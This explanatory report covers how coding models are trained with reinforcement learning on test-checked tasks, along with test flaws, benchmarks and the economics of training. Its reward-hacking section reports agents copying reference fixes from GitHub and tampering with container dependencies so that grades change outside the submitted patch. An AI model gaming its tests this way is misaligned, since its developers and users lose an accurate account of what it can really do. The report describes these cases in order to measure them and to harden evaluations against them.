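# Why reinforcement learning on verifiable coding tasks makes software skill lead other AI capabilities

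## What is reinforcement learning on verifiable coding tasks?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable coding tasks is a way to train a language model to program. The model attempts a programming problem, and a computer program checks the result, usually by running tests, so no person has to read the code. The training system then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The large AI developers have relied on this method since 2024, and it is one of the main possible explanations for why their models are so much better at software than at most other work.

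A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how probable each next token is. All training changes these weights, but different kinds of training get the signal for how to change them from different sources.

### Three sources of a training signal

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in a very large body of text, including a lot of source code. This gives the model most of its knowledge. But this training rewards the model for matching existing text, and code that looks right can still fail when someone runs it.

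A second signal comes from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would favour. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A model can also make the comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model judge pairs of answers for the general-purpose part of R1's training, and kept 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek did not use such learned rewards for mathematics and code, because it had found that models learn to exploit them. In the last stage of training, it used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

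Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter on these methods, describes the two standard cases. For a math problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as specified.

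Developers usually apply all three to the same model, and the order matters. RLVR can only strengthen successes the model already produces occasionally, so it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### One task, from bug report to score

Many coding tasks in current training sets follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from GitHub, the website where programmers share and discuss code. Each project's code is stored in a repository, which holds the current files and every earlier version of them. Each saved version is called a commit. Users report bugs in "issues". Programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them.

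When developers fix a reported issue and update the project's tests, they produce nearly everything a training task needs. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

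One of these tasks concerns sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had screened, gives this one as an example of a good task.

An attempt begins in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and tools. The system loads the sympy repository into it at the commit before the human fix, so the bug is still there. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* documentation, Epoch AI runs these tasks in containers without network access and deletes all repository history after the date of the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the answer.

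The model receives the bug report and access to the code, but not the tests. On average the report is 195 words long and the codebase about 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place in the code. The model writes a command, the container runs it, and the model sees the output before writing the next command. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the model can use ordinary shell commands, some search tools, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, and a submit command that ends the attempt. For the sympy bug, a model might search for `kernS`, open the file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines, run its own check and submit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Because the task takes many steps and uses tools, programmers call it agentic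 and call the model an agent.

After the submission, the verifier runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass. In this task, one of them checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something else. A typical SWE-bench task has about 50 pass-to-pass tests.

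The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. If the model finds the faulty line but mistypes the correction, the rollout scores 0, the same as if the model had never opened the file. *VerlTool* (2025), a software framework for this training, uses the same rule and adds time limits. A rollout that runs past 20 minutes also scores 0, and the system leaves it out of the weight update. The score can be misleading because sometimes the tests are flawed, or a model passes them without fixing the bug (reward hacking).

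### From scores to weights

Reinforcement learning uses test scores to update the model, whereas a benchmark only measures its performance. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks of the SWE-bench type, drawn from about 3,400 repositories, and filtered them down to 7,249, partly by running each task's tests 50 times and discarding tasks whose results varied. Their starting model often formatted its commands incorrectly, so they first let it attempt the tasks, collected 6,548 successful rollouts and fine-tuned the model on these. They then began reinforcement learning. In each round, the system picks a batch of tasks, generates ten rollouts for each with the current model, runs the tests, compares the ten scores, and updates the weights. The model learns from its own attempts, so neither a person nor a stronger model has to demonstrate the solution.

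The comparison step most often follows group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go, so that the system can tell a good result from a merely expected one. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with its siblings on the same task. If a group has *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

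$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts on the sympy bug and 2 of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

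The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, in proportion to the advantages. Two restraints keep the step small. For each rollout the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the new weights and under the old ones, and the quantity it tries to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

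averaged over the group. "Clip" means that values of ρ outside the band count as the edge of the band. With ε at 0.2, say, the system gains nothing by making a successful rollout more than 20% likelier in one update. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the price of drifting. Many later recipes loosen the clipping or drop the drift penalty.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a passing rollout wasted ten commands on the wrong file, the update reinforces those commands too, and training separates useful behaviour from accidental behaviour only over many rollouts. This makes credit assignment imprecise for attempts that run to dozens of steps.

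The size of the push also depends on how rare the outcome was:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The weights don't change in the first and last rows. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The same holds if all eight pass. The model therefore learns from a task only when some rollouts pass and others fail. Golubev and colleagues drop groups in which all the rewards are equal.

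Developers therefore have to match tasks to the model's current ability. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that build training tasks for them, heard repeatedly that a task should have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, every rollout in a group of 8 fails 85% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for a group of 64. One interviewee would retire a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy, so the developer must keep finding harder problems that a program can still check.

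### From o1 to software agents

OpenAI brought the approach to wide attention in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 kept improving as more computing power was used for reinforcement learning. It also described a variant trained further for programming contests, but did not give the algorithm.

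In January 2025, DeepSeek published the training recipe for R1-Zero, an experimental model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with GRPO without training on worked examples in between. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Fixed rules rewarded answers that matched the known answer in mathematics, programs that passed test cases in contest programming, and, less importantly, correct formatting. Contest problems are self-contained, so the model writes a single program and has no repository to search.

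Researchers next applied reinforcement learning to real software, at first without running the code. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model on issues and fixes from GitHub. Setting up millions of old projects so that their tests would run was too expensive, so they rewarded the model for how closely the text of its fix resembled the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1, with −1 for a malformed answer. This reward is easy to compute, but a correct fix scores lower if it is written differently from the human one.

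During 2025 researchers built the missing environments. According to the survey in *SWE-MILE* (2026), SWE-Gym first turned real GitHub issues into training tasks with working test runs. R2E-Gym then generated tasks and tests automatically, and SWE-smith planted artificial bugs in real code, which raised the number of tasks to the tens of thousands. With these environments available, several groups trained agents on whole rollouts. One of them, Golubev and colleagues, raised their model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39%. The Chinese company Alibaba ran 20,000 environments in parallel to train Qwen3-Coder, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

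By 2026, reinforcement learning on verifiable coding tasks was ordinary industrial practice. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor took a strong general model, continued its pretraining, and then applied reinforcement learning to make a specialised programming agent with about a trillion weights. Some research has shifted to logistics, because every rollout needs its own copy of a software environment, which the system must set up and reset. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this overhead. The tasks have also grown. Barber and Denain describe environments that include the issue trackers and editors a working programmer uses, and some research groups now ask models to write entire repositories.

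### The time horizon

As the tasks grew longer, researchers wanted a measure of progress that did not depend on the score on any one benchmark. The most widely cited is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by the time a skilled human needs.

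To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and measures the length of each by the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's chance of success still varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

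The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. These properties also make a task suitable for RLVR, so the time horizon measures models on the kind of work their training favours. METR found that models do worse on messy tasks, where goals are unclear, feedback is slow or other people are involved. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026,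 it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

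## Why is programming work so cheap to check, and when does the check fail?

Programming work is quick to check only because programmers write tests. Reading another person's code closely enough to be sure it works can take as long as writing it. With a test, somebody does the slow thinking once, when writing the test, and a computer can then run it on every later attempt.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, builds a general claim on this observation. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. People can widen the gap by preparing the check in advance, with an answer key for a mathematics problem or test cases for a program. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives no unit for either quantity, so "proportional" is a loose word here, but he does list five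 properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution (low noise).
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, which allows a continuous reward.

The table applies these conditions to four kinds of work. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

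| Condition | Fixing a bug | Writing a legal brief | Running a wet-lab experiment | Managing a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mostly: the crash is gone or it isn't | Partial: citations are right or wrong, but lawyers disagree about arguments | Often: the protein binds or it doesn't | Little |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Hours for a reader, months for a court | Days to weeks | Months to years |
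| Many at once | Thousands of copies | As many as there are lawyers to read them | Limited by equipment and materials | One team can't start over for a second attempt |
| Low noise | Yes, if the tests are good | No: a ruling also depends on the facts and the judge | Moderate: repeating the experiment helps | No: luck and the market intervene |
| Ranking | Poor: usually pass or fail | Possible, but readers differ | Good: a yield is a number | Only through stand-ins such as staff turnover |

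A wet-lab experiment does better than bug fixing in the last row, but this is only a small disadvantage for programming. As Wei notes, averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a continuous score, and GRPO works by comparing the rollouts in a group. The two-week wait for each wet-lab result is a much bigger handicap, because a model needs many rounds of attempts to improve.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much slower progress on those tasks has been. Even when a task is easy to check, a model must sometimes succeed at it to learn. A computer can instantly check a guess at a long random password, but a model would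 learn nothing from guessing because every attempt would fail.

### What software supplies

Maintainers of public software projects have already built many checks for their own use, and collections such as SWE-bench gather them. In most other fields, an AI developer would have to build a check for every task.

Containers also give every attempt the same starting point. If a model deletes half the project's files, the system discards the container and starts a new one from the same image. Laboratory samples and teams of people can't be reset this way. The containers don't affect one another, so the developer can run as many at once as the hardware allows.

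Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at fixing a bug, and the test suite takes two minutes to run. Checking every attempt takes 128 container-minutes, or two minutes in total if 64 containers run at once. At a dollar per container-hour, that costs $2.13. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs 30 minutes to check each attempt would take 32 hours and cost $3,200.

This difference determines what is feasible over a whole training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Expert review at $50 per attempt would have cost about $266 million.

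The illustration leaves out the computing power needed to generate the attempts. It also leaves out the considerable work of writing the tests and making sure they are right.

### Is checking always easier than solving?

NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Many people who believe that checking is easier than solving in general often cite this as support, but it applies only to problems that are easy to check in the first place.

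Outside that class, checking can be harder than writing. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints a word, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

If a program is too tangled to judge, the customer can send it back and ask for a plainer one or for a proof along with it. This works for much everyday delegation, but less well if the author gains from getting something past the check, because a bad solution may then look plain and sound.

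Security is a good test of the disagreement. Someone who claims that a program has a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. No similar demonstration can show that a program has no vulnerabilities, because that claim covers every possible input. Fixing every flaw that a reviewer points out doesn't prove it either. Few people can name a flaw that nobody was able to recognise, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because most would go unnoticed.

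Unit tests check only whether code gives the right output on the tested inputs. Reinforcement learning makes any code that passes more likely, including code that is wrong on every other input. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit gaps in the tests even if the model has no intention to deceive.

### The arithmetic of false passes

A test suite can reject a correct fix, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. False positives matter most on hard tasks, because so many of the attempts are wrong.

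Suppose the tests accept every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If the model truly solves a share *s* of its attempts, the share of passes that are genuine is

$$\frac{s}{s + 0.05\,(1-s)}$$

| Attempts truly solved | Genuine passes per 1,000 attempts | False passes per 1,000 attempts | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
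| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |

The lower rows matter because developers look for tasks that the model can barely solve, with pass rates as low as 2–3%. Screening by pass rate doesn't filter out tasks that the model never solves, because with these tests they still show a pass rate of 5% and so look suitable for training.

### How often real tests are wrong

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, so its 500 tasks should be among the least flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

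In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce details of one particular solution. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. One sympy task describes a single issue, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

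OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming could have raised it only a little.

A model could still raise its score by remembering the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

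In July 2026, less than five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 broken, and engineers working five to a task found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

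The flaws all arise because maintainers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion among people who know the project. They have no reason to write a test that every correct solution would pass and every wrong one would fail.

An audit of failed tasks mostly finds tests that are too strict, so finding lenient tests requires examining the attempts that passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applies stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the top 30 agents on a leaderboard, and the stronger tests reject 2,184 of them (19.8%). In one task, the original tests used only text strings as passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that fail on other kinds of input.

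Training sets usually get less scrutiny than benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, one of the main public collections. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each assertion (a single check within a test) against the bug report. If either model flagged an assertion as unfair, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed from the human one. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix.

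By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. That figure depends on models' opinions about which alternative fixes were reasonable, so two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged assertions.

To count a test as lenient, they required a script showing that a passing patch broke something that had worked before. At least 26% of 1,854 distinct passing patches did so. The starting model passed about half of its attempts on these tasks. At that pass rate, if tests accepted 5% of wrong patches, only about 5% of passing patches would be wrong. That is well below 26%, so the assumption in the table above was mild.

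### What the errors do to training

Models learn from these tests all the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why with a simplified model of GRPO. Let TPR be the share of correct attempts that pass and FPR the share of wrong attempts that pass. The difference, *J* = TPR − FPR, measures how informative the tests are. If *p* is the probability that the model produces a wrong solution, then during training it changes as

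$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, everything on the right except *J* has a fixed sign, so *J* decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong solutions die out. If it is negative, they take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards, its performance did reverse as *J* crossed zero.

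In the false-pass example, a correct attempt always passes and a wrong one passes one time in twenty, so *J* is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 whatever the solve rate. The update therefore still favours correct attempts even when only 17% of passes are genuine, but it does so more slowly. The ratio *J*/σ is the average difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong attempt. When the model solves 1% of its attempts, the false passes reduce this difference from about 10 to 4, which makes learning 2.5 times slower. At a solve rate of 10%, they reduce it only from 3.3 to 2.7.

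In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. To corrupt the rewards, they inverted all the test results for a group of attempts with a fixed probability. At inversion rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the run with uncorrupted rewards, although at 20% the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. At rates of 40% and above, the score fell sharply.

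They also replaced the test run with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.90 for real tests. Each judge had only one run, but the gap suggests that executing the code helps.

These experiments used random errors, redrawn each time the model attempted a task. With real tests, the error is the same every time, so a wrong program that passes once will always pass, and the error never averages out. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of solution all earn the reward, the one that was most probable at the start crowds out the others. A wrong program that always passes should therefore crowd out correct ones if it was the most probable at the start.

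*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) measured how much such persistent errors harm training. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five times with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on held-out tasks, the models trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the others, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

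About half of the falsely rewarded programs were verifiably wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training therefore seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. This result comes from small models, short problems and 400 training steps, so it is weak evidence about a frontier model working for hours in a large codebase.

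In full repositories, bad tests do make training measurably less effective. Zhang, Xu and their colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs each. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 62.6% after training on the audited tasks and 60.2% after training on the original ones. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores were 56.2% and 53.5%. The model had scored 53.8% on SWE-bench Pro before training, so the original tasks did not improve its performance there.

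An easier remedy, dropping every task that the model never solves, did not help. GRPO leaves the weights unchanged when all attempts at a task fail, so these tasks waste computing power but do little other harm, even though 74% of those in the original set had a test that rejects correct fixes. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves are worse, and they made up about a fifth of the groups of attempts that changed the weights. One of these tasks is to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test accepts only the exact sentence that the human programmer wrote, so training rewards the model for reproducing that sentence.

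A developer could not detect any of this from the training reward. The set without never-solved tasks produced the highest training reward, but training on it gave no better average results on held-out tasks than training on the original set.

Zhang and colleagues found no detectable gain from adding tests against false positives, which fits Chuyifei Zhang's result. However, the tests in the held-out benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches would not necessarily score higher.

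### Reward hacking in coding environments

Most of the false passes described so far are ordinary mistakes that the tests miss. A capable agent can also pass without doing the task. This is well documented on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from public projects with official fixes online. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes remained. In a later check with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix.

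Programmers routinely look for existing fixes, so copying one isn't necessarily deceptive. But the score then measures searching instead of programming.

When agents could no longer fetch a fix over the network, some altered the project's dependencies inside the container instead. The original benchmark ran its tests in that same container, so these changes could affect the grade without appearing in the submitted patch.

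Dan and colleagues observed this while testing finished models. Training environments use the same containers and hidden tests, and during training a trick that works gets a positive advantage, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. Chuyifei Zhang cites other experiments in which models exploited their grading more as training went on, and one in which a model that had learned to cheat on its tests became more broadly misaligned.

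### How to make better tests

The simplest improvement is to add tests. Programs can generate them in bulk, as they did with the 105 per task for MBPP, but each test for a full repository needs more care. Zhang, Xu and their colleagues had language models look for a counterexample to each suspect patch, meaning a script that gives the same output on the original code and the human fix but a different one on the patch. The researchers kept a script as a new test only if it passed on the human fix and on every patch that the models hadn't judged a false positive. The resulting 493 tests, for 143 tasks, caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches from training.

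Tests that are too strict need a different repair, because the instructions usually leave out something the tests require. Zhang, Xu and their colleagues added the missing requirement to the bug report and left the tests unchanged. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the starting model's passes from zero to seven out of eight. But only 184 of 588 repairs passed a second audit without giving away the solution.

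Dan and colleagues added a human check for SWE-bench Pro. One engineer revised a task's instructions, then a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a fix from the revised instructions alone. The team kept the revision only if that fix passed the hidden tests. If the tests themselves were at fault, the team discarded the task, because rewriting a test to match the instructions would change what the task measures.

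To guard against reward hacking, they cut off all network access except the connection to the model. They also copy each submitted patch into a fresh container before running the tests, so changes the agent made outside the patch don't count.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of these had faults in the grading setup or the container, such as a test process that ran out of memory. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which suggests that faults in the benchmark caused many of the leading models' failures on the old version.

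AI can take over part of this work. Chuyifei Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The count predicted where false rewards would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For SWE-Gym, Claude reached the same verdict as the full audit on 91% of tasks, and GPT on 95%, by reading the tests without running anything.

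Developers still need human experts, but they pay them per task rather than per attempt. For SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging every problem flagged in the last round of audits. At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that is about $55 for each of the 731 original tasks, roughly the cost of having an expert review a single attempt.

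## Why do developers put so much of their training into software?

Ease of checking can't be the only reason developers put so much training into software, because mathematics is at least as easy to check and needs neither a container nor a test suite. OpenAI trained o1 on both subjects. Yet in early 2026 Barber and Denain reported that coding remained a major source of demand for training tasks, while one of their interviewees thought that "math might be shrinking". Another said that math tasks are easy to create but do less to improve a model's other abilities.

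AI companies have other reasons to focus on software. Customers pay for coding tools, and the companies want to automate their own research, much of which is programming. Their staff can also judge code, and coding products supply records of real work to train on.

### What developers pay for training tasks

The market for training tasks is mostly private, so Barber and Denain's interviews are a rare source of information on its prices. Nine of their 18 interviewees spoke with them and nine answered in writing. They quote everyone anonymously, and the interviewees who sell RL environments (the software settings in which a model acts during training) have an incentive to say the market is growing.

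Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task can in rare cases cost $20,000. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

The developer must also pay for the computing power to train on each task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a startup that sells environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, derive it as follows:

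- One attempt uses 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, which costs $7.50.
- The model makes 64 attempts at the task, which costs $480.
- The developer uses the task in five training runs, which costs $2,400.

The result depends heavily on the first line, where the 500,000 tokens were a forecast for a year ahead. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt that Mechanize was seeing in August 2025, the total is $480. The $15 is what customers paid to use the model Grok 4, which includes a profit margin. If the computing cost a third of that, the estimate would fall from $2,400 to $800. Erdil and his colleagues also had a commercial interest in their conclusion that developers should buy better and more expensive tasks to avoid wasting computing power.

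Total spending is harder to establish. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, though actual spending may have been much lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to only $450 million. OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data of all kinds in one year and less after that, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

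Mercor, which hires experts to create training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. The Information found these numbers in a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers. Both amounts include much more than coding environments.

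No developer publishes the share of its training that goes to code. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say coding environments are in highest demand, but they give no percentage. Even a full list of purchases wouldn't show the share, because developers can produce coding tasks automatically from public repositories. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 such tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at the prices in the interviews would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. A replica of a single website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. A developer could therefore spend most of its environment budget on office software and still train mostly on code.

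Computing power costs far more than the tasks. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion of environments would equal about 2.5% of a year's computing bill. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. We would need to know how developers divide this computing power to tell how much of their effort goes into software. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

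### Paying customers

The best evidence on revenue is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company reported revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

These revenue figures are also totals for the whole company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, without separating the two. Anthropic's revenue from coding could therefore be well below the totals.

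Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for something other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month each on average. About 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 a year, and an organisation would need over 110 of these non-coding users to reach that amount. Programmers may therefore account for much of the heavy spending, but we would need their average cost to confirm it.

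AI developers may put so much of their training into software because coding agents can bring in more revenue than chatbots. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from businesses that pay per token, and an agent that spends an hour reading files, editing code and running tests uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question. As models can finish longer software tasks, each programmer can become a larger customer.

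### Automating AI research

Better coding models are also useful to the companies that make them. Their researchers write code to prepare data, run experiments and train models, so these companies would have a reason to train models on coding even if they had no customers for coding tools.

The companies say they want to automate this work. Kourabi and Patel note that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

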